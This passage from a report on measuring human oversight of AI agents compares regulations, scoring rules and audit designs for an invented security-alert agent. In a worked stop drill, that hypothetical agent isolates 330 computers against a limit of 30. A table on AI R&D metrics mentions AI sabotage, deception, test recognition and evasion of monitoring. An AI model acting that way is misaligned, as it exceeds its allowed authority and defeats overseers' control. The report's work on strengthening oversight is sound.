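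One of the framework's case studies covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. An engineer can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but the software asks for approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. These are sensible ways to reduce the number of requests and make each one clearer. However, the case study describes the controls in more detail than their effect, and it gives no figures for how many dangerous commands the engineers reject.

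### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST is still deciding what guidance to develop. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It also asked the public for information about securing agents.

A draft concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is more directly relevant to evidence of oversight. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how organisations can identify agents and control their access. One use they suggest is an agent that analyses security information and recommends or takes action, much like the alert agent. They consider this use riskier than ordinary office work because security data is sensitive.

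The paper asks how to make logs of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof, and how to connect each action to the person who authorised it. It also asks about non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone cannot later deny an action. Suppose an analyst approves a request to disable an account, and the system signs her approval with a key only she can use. An auditor could then establish that she approved that request, even if the agent's own log were wrong.

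Signing approvals in this way would make them much harder to forge, but it would not show that anyone had checked the requests. If Anthropic's testers had signed their decisions, the records would contain 910 authentic approvals of dangerous commands. The signatures would still help in a seeded-error test, because the company could be sure who had approved each wrong request.

The planned result is a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. For now, the paper consists of questions and proposals, so it sets no requirements for organisations to meet.

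### The texts compared

None of these texts sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

| Text | Binding? | What must exist | What must be shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | People can oversee it effectively, but with no set measure |
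| **AI Act, Articles 12 and 26** | Yes, for the same systems and dates | Competent overseers with authority; logs kept for six months | No test of overseers or of reconstruction |
| **AI Act, literacy duty** | Yes, already, for all AI systems | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | No specific level of literacy |
| **European and ISO standards** | No, but a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance | Not settled until the standards are final | Not settled until the standards are final |
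| **Six-agency guidance** | No | Human approval for high-impact actions; registry; logs | The agent's security and the incident response, but not the overseers' ability to catch errors |
| **Singapore's framework, version 1.5** | No | Approval points and trained overseers | Continued effectiveness of oversight, using override rates, response times and unusual reviewers |
| **NIST concept paper** | No, draft | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

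## How can the measures be combined into one judgement?

No law or official guidance defines which results are good enough, so a company has to decide whether to give its agent more, less or the same autonomy. Managers often want a single score for this decision, and the obvious one is an average of the measures.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a company scores two agents from 0 to 100 on the five properties:

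| Property | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 100 | 75 |
| Explainable | 100 | 75 |
| Auditable | 100 | 75 |
| Reproducible | 100 | 75 |
| Correctable | 0 | 75 |
| **Average** | **80** | **75** |

Agent A has the higher average even though nobody can stop it. Its perfect logs would show the company what damage the agent had done, but the company could not have prevented that damage.

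Giving correctability more weight does not solve the problem. If correctability counts for half the score, agent A gets 50 and still beats an agent that scores 49 on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that the same thing can happen with any weighted average of two or more measures.

Averaging the measures assumes that strength in one area can fully make up for weakness in another, as Munda and Nardo argue in work on country rankings that *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites. The measures also need a common scale. Five points of re-run agreement may matter much more or much less than five points of hit rate, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that converting both to a zero-to-one scale does not make those points equally important.

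### Three rules compared

| Rule | Result for agents A and B | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | A wins, 80 to 75 | Describing a general trend, or ranking agents that have already met every minimum |
| **Weakest link:** the lowest score counts | B wins, 75 to 0 | When one failure defeats everything else, and the scores are comparable |
| **Minimum thresholds for each kind of action** | A may not take any action that someone might need to stop | Deciding what an agent may do |

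Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compared several such rules in a mathematical model of audits. They graded each audit from 0 to 3 on the auditor's independence, on how little technology the auditor shared with the audited agent, and on how hard the evidence was to falsify, which gives 64 possible combinations. Averaging the grades overstated the audit's worst-case effectiveness in 92% of combinations, while using the lowest grade overstated it in 27%. But the lowest grade was too pessimistic more often, in 23% of combinations compared with 5% for the average. These results depend on assumed values, so they illustrate how the rules behave but do not measure real audits.

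Some indexes mix the rules. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a geometric mean, which lowers the total more for a low score than an ordinary average does. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary average of about 78 but a geometric mean of 56. Because even this may be too lenient, the index also caps the total below the level needed for release if there is a serious defect or missing evidence. Bousetouane works for the company behind the index, but capping the score for missing evidence is a good idea, because if tests that were not run were simply left out, a company could get a better score by testing less.

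Thresholds can fail an audit that finds more faults than one they pass. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an audit that fell short of their proposed minimum for high-risk systems found 52% of faults in the worst case, while one that just met it found 46%. The first audit's strength in two areas outweighed a small shortfall in the third. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which discusses minimum requirements for people who use AI, says researchers should justify the cut-offs and check how often they pass or fail someone wrongly. A company should do the same with its cut-offs for overseeing agents. But thresholds still seem worth an occasional unfair failure, because they stop tidy logs from making up for a stop control that doesn't work.

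### A one-page assessment

Here are the invented company's results for the alert agent. The ranges are 95% intervals, except for inventory coverage, where the range is rougher.

| Measure | Result | Based on | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage, all agents | 87.5% | 140 of an estimated 160 agents | 78% to 93% |
| Inventory coverage, agents that can change access | 60% | 6 of an estimated 10 agents | Very uncertain |
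| Violations that took effect | 0.03% | 3 of 10,050 attempted actions | 0.01% to 0.09% |
| Contradicted explanations | 7.5% | 6 of 80 requests with a checkable fact | 3.5% to 15% |
| Reconstruction success, disabled accounts | 60% | 6 of 10 decisions | 31% to 83% |
| Re-run agreement | 94% | 200 difficult alerts, five runs each | 91.5% to 96.5% |
| Intervention time | 14 minutes | One stop drill | Unknown |
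| Overseers' hit rate | 60% | 24 of 40 wrong requests | 45% to 74% |
| Overseers' false-alarm rate | 10% | 4 of 40 correct requests | 4% to 23% |
| Intrusions wrongly closed | 25% | 5 of 20 intrusions | 11% to 47% |

The ranges allow only for chance, not for seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones.

The 60% hit rate also covers only requests to disable accounts. For closed alerts, the rate cannot be much above 1%, because analysts check so few of them. A page that reported 60% for the whole agent would greatly overstate the hit rate for closed alerts, which are the agent's most dangerous decisions.

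### From the figures to a decision

The company should set its minimums before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the agent meets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors of leading AI companies register their questions, measures and criteria in advance.

The company can set a minimum hit rate based on how much harm it is willing to accept. The agent makes about 10 wrong requests to disable an account each month. If the company can tolerate three wrongly disabled accounts a month, its analysts have to catch seven of the 10, so the minimum hit rate is 70%.

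The company then widens the agent's autonomy if the whole plausible range meets the minimum, and withdraws it if the whole range falls short. If the minimum lies inside the range, the company keeps the current arrangement and collects more evidence. For irreversible actions, it should treat an uncertain result as a failure.

| Action | Minimum | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert's priority without approval (new) | At most 10% wrong | 12 of 300 wrong in a trial, or 4% (2% to 7%) | Widen |
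| Disable an account with approval | Analysts catch at least 70% of wrong requests | 60% (45% to 74%) | Keep, and test more |
| Isolate computers alone | At most 30 isolated before the agent stops | 330 in the stop drill | Withdraw until the limit works |
| Close alerts alone | At most 10% of intrusions missed | 25% (11% to 47%) | Withdraw in part |

The agent may now raise an alert's priority, because a mistake takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it may not lower the priority, because analysts could then miss an intrusion.

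The result for disabled accounts is inconclusive. If the company seeds another 120 errors and analysts again catch 60%, the range for all 160 will narrow to 52–67% and the arrangement will fail. In any case, the results do not support letting the agent disable accounts without approval.

In the stop drill, the agent isolated 330 computers despite the company's recorded limit of 30 a day, so no software was enforcing the limit. Good results elsewhere on the page cannot make up for this fault. Until an engineer fixes the limit and repeats the drill, an analyst has to approve each isolation. The repair is urgent because 400 approvals a month, at three minutes each, take 20 hours and give intruders more time.

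Closed alerts are the hardest case. The agent clearly fails the minimum, but withdrawing it completely would leave about 6,000 alerts a month unread again, and the company would probably miss even more intrusions. Failing the minimum means that something has to change, but the company still has to compare the alternatives. It could have analysts review the 480 closures that concern administrators' accounts, which would take 24 hours a month, and let the agent close the rest while engineers investigate the misses. The head of security operations would have to accept the remaining risk in writing.

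*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reaches a similar position without a combined score. It proposes expanding what an agent may do only where evidence shows that the agent's authority is bounded, people can detect failures, and the system can recover safely. A more capable agent may deserve less authority than a simpler one if its actions are harder to verify. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it.

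### What missing agents do to the other figures

Every figure on the page except coverage describes an agent the company knows about. Suppose the six listed agents that can change access all have overseers who catch 60% of errors, and nobody oversees the four unlisted ones. If all ten make equally many errors, the company catches 36% of them:

Company-wide hit rate = share of errors made by listed agents × hit rate for those agents = 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

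If each unlisted agent makes twice as many errors as a listed one, the figure falls to about 26%. Even if analysts caught every error they could see, the company would catch only 60% of all errors in the first case and 43% in the second.

The same limit applies to the other measures. A 14-minute intervention time is no use for an agent that nobody knows how to stop, and staff in a drill cannot reconstruct an agent's decisions if nobody keeps its logs. The company can therefore use the page to decide about the alert agent, but not to tell its board that its agents are under control.

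Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that each important record state which population it covers, what it leaves out and why, and whether the observation was complete. For example, if a scan of employees' laptops stopped halfway, its result is evidence only about the laptops it reached, even if nobody has tampered with the record.

### A worked attempt from AI development

AI companies face the same question when they use AI to develop AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this work, several of which concern oversight. It distinguishes between the oversight people can carry out (capacity), the oversight they actually carry out (achieved) and the oversight the work needs (demand). The "oversight gap" is the difference between demand and achieved oversight.

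| Metric | What it tracks | Where the data comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team experiments | Capacity: share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | Company's tests | The AI was told to misbehave, so the result does not show how often it would |
| Staff survey | Capacity: how much AI helps with oversight | Self-report | Staff may misjudge the benefit |
| Headcount | Capacity and achieved: researchers available | Personnel records | Numbers change for many reasons |
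| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Achieved and demand: AI's role, and how people oversaw it | Self-report | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Time allocation | Achieved: hours spent reviewing AI's work | Tracking software | Time spent does not show quality |
| Oversight retrospectives | Achieved and demand: defects in AI's work, by level of review | Company's records | Later checks may miss defects too |
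| Misalignment evaluations | Demand: tendency to sabotage or deceive | Company's and outsiders' tests | Models may recognise a test |
| Subversion incidents | Demand: real attempts to undermine the work | Monitoring | AI may evade detection |
| Permission lists | Demand: what AI may do without review | Company's documents | Practice may differ from the list |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring effective oversight. A company would take a random selection of AI-generated work, such as code changes, and record who reviewed each item, what defects it had and when someone found them. This would show how many defects got past reviewers and were found later. However, companies probably review their riskiest code most carefully, so reviewed code could contain more defects than unreviewed code even if the reviewers were good.

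Chan and colleagues rate the retrospectives as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Time allocation, permission lists and the survey on high-stakes decisions are easier starting points. A company that used only these three would learn how much oversight it needs and how long people spend on it, but not whether reviewers catch errors.

Most of the data would come from the AI companies. Only the two surveys rely directly on what staff say, but outsiders would struggle to verify the other figures too. A company might also understate its use of AI to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys, and that governments be allowed to collect sensitive figures confidentially.

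The paper recommends reading the metrics together rather than combining them into a score or setting minimums. For instance, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in the AI's work were increasing. This approach is sensible for a first attempt, since nobody yet knows what normal values look like, but it doesn't specify what result should make a company slow down.

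### How targets spoil the measures

Once people are rewarded for a figure, they find ways to improve it that have nothing to do with oversight. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later made the more general claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

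**Inventory coverage** rises if the company searches only where it expects to find registered agents. In the earlier example, the company estimated coverage of 75% from the network logs. If it had searched only the IT department's logs, it would have found 60 agents, 54 of them registered, and reported 90% without registering any more agents.

**Intervention time** depends on when the clock starts and stops. A team that counted from when the analyst noticed until the main process ended would report 4 minutes for the drill instead of 14.

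**The hit rate** rises if overseers know what is coming. In June 2003, the US Department of Energy tested the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site that stores enriched uranium. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the test was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, but two guards had seen computer simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly beforehand. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by the government watchdog group POGO, adds that people described similar leaks in earlier years, including which building and wall the mock attackers would target.

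Random samples make some of this harder. After the month has ended, someone outside the team should draw the decisions for a reconstruction drill, so that nobody can tidy up the records for those decisions in advance. Seeded errors should also stay secret from the analysts and their managers.

Pairing measures helps because two figures are harder to fake when improving one tends to worsen the other. The false-alarm rate, for example, is a check on the hit rate. A team can shorten its intervention time by pausing the agent at every alarm, so the company should also count unnecessary pauses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using several kinds of measure and regularly comparing them with real outcomes. For the alert agent, that means checking whether months with better scores also have fewer missed intrusions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also recommends attaching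 evidence to every score, which would have exposed the four-minute claim.

### Who should do the assessing?

The team that runs the agent has an interest in good results, and outside assessors can have one too. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third Party Auditors and The Response of Polluting Firms* found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher.

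Researchers tried a different system at 233 of 473 plants, according to UChicago Urban Labs. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and compared their readings with independent checks. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations, adds that the fee was fixed and that auditors received a bonus for accuracy in the second year. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and plants polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

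Brundage and colleagues think internal audit teams depend too much on their employer to give outsiders credible assurance about a leading AI company. An outside auditor may also go easy on a client to win more work, even if the fee does not depend on the findings, so they want research into alternatives, such as having insurers or regulators pay the auditor. For the invented company's own decisions, an assessor from another department is probably enough, provided she does not report to the head of security operations, but the company needs an outside assessor if it wants to convince its customers.

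An assessor who uses AI should use a different model from the agent's. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, a second agent built on the same model caught about 10% of the faults the first missed, while one from a different supplier caught about 51%. An in-house team with a different model and tamper-evident records also did better than an outside firm using the audited agent's own model. The exact figures rest on assumptions, but two copies of a model could easily misread the same log in the same way.

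### What is worth measuring?

A measurement is worth making only if the result could change an important decision. The seeded-error test of the approvers takes about 87 hours over four months, or 22 hours a month. If it led to improvements that raised the hit rate from 60% to 80%, the company would wrongly disable two fewer accounts a month. That would save six hours a month if each mistake takes three hours of work. Running the test permanently is therefore not worth the time for ordinary employees' accounts, though the test may be worthwhile before a decision to remove the approval step.

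The monthly review of closed alerts about administrators takes 24 hours. If finding an intrusion early saves 500 hours of repair work, the review saves more time than it takes even if it finds only one extra intrusion every 20 months.

A small organisation cannot do everything on the one-page assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a basic audit may be beyond a small startup. A firm with one part-time security specialist could start with these steps, in this order:

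1. List the agents that can change access, delete data or close alerts, and what each is allowed to do.
2. Remove the permissions they do not need, then use each agent's own credentials to attempt the most harmful forbidden actions.
3. Stop each agent in a drill and restore something it has changed.
4. Every month, check 20 randomly chosen decisions against records the agent does not control.
5. Give whoever approves requests 10 seeded errors.

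The first three steps take priority because they limit damage even if the overseer misses everything. Re-run agreement and tests of explanations can wait.

Ten seeded errors can show that oversight is failing, but they are too few to prove that it works, since an approver who catches all 10 might still miss more than a quarter of errors in the long run. If she catches none, her long-run hit rate is unlikely to be above 28%, and the firm should stop relying on her approval. It can then limit the agent to making recommendations, although whoever carries them out still has to check them.
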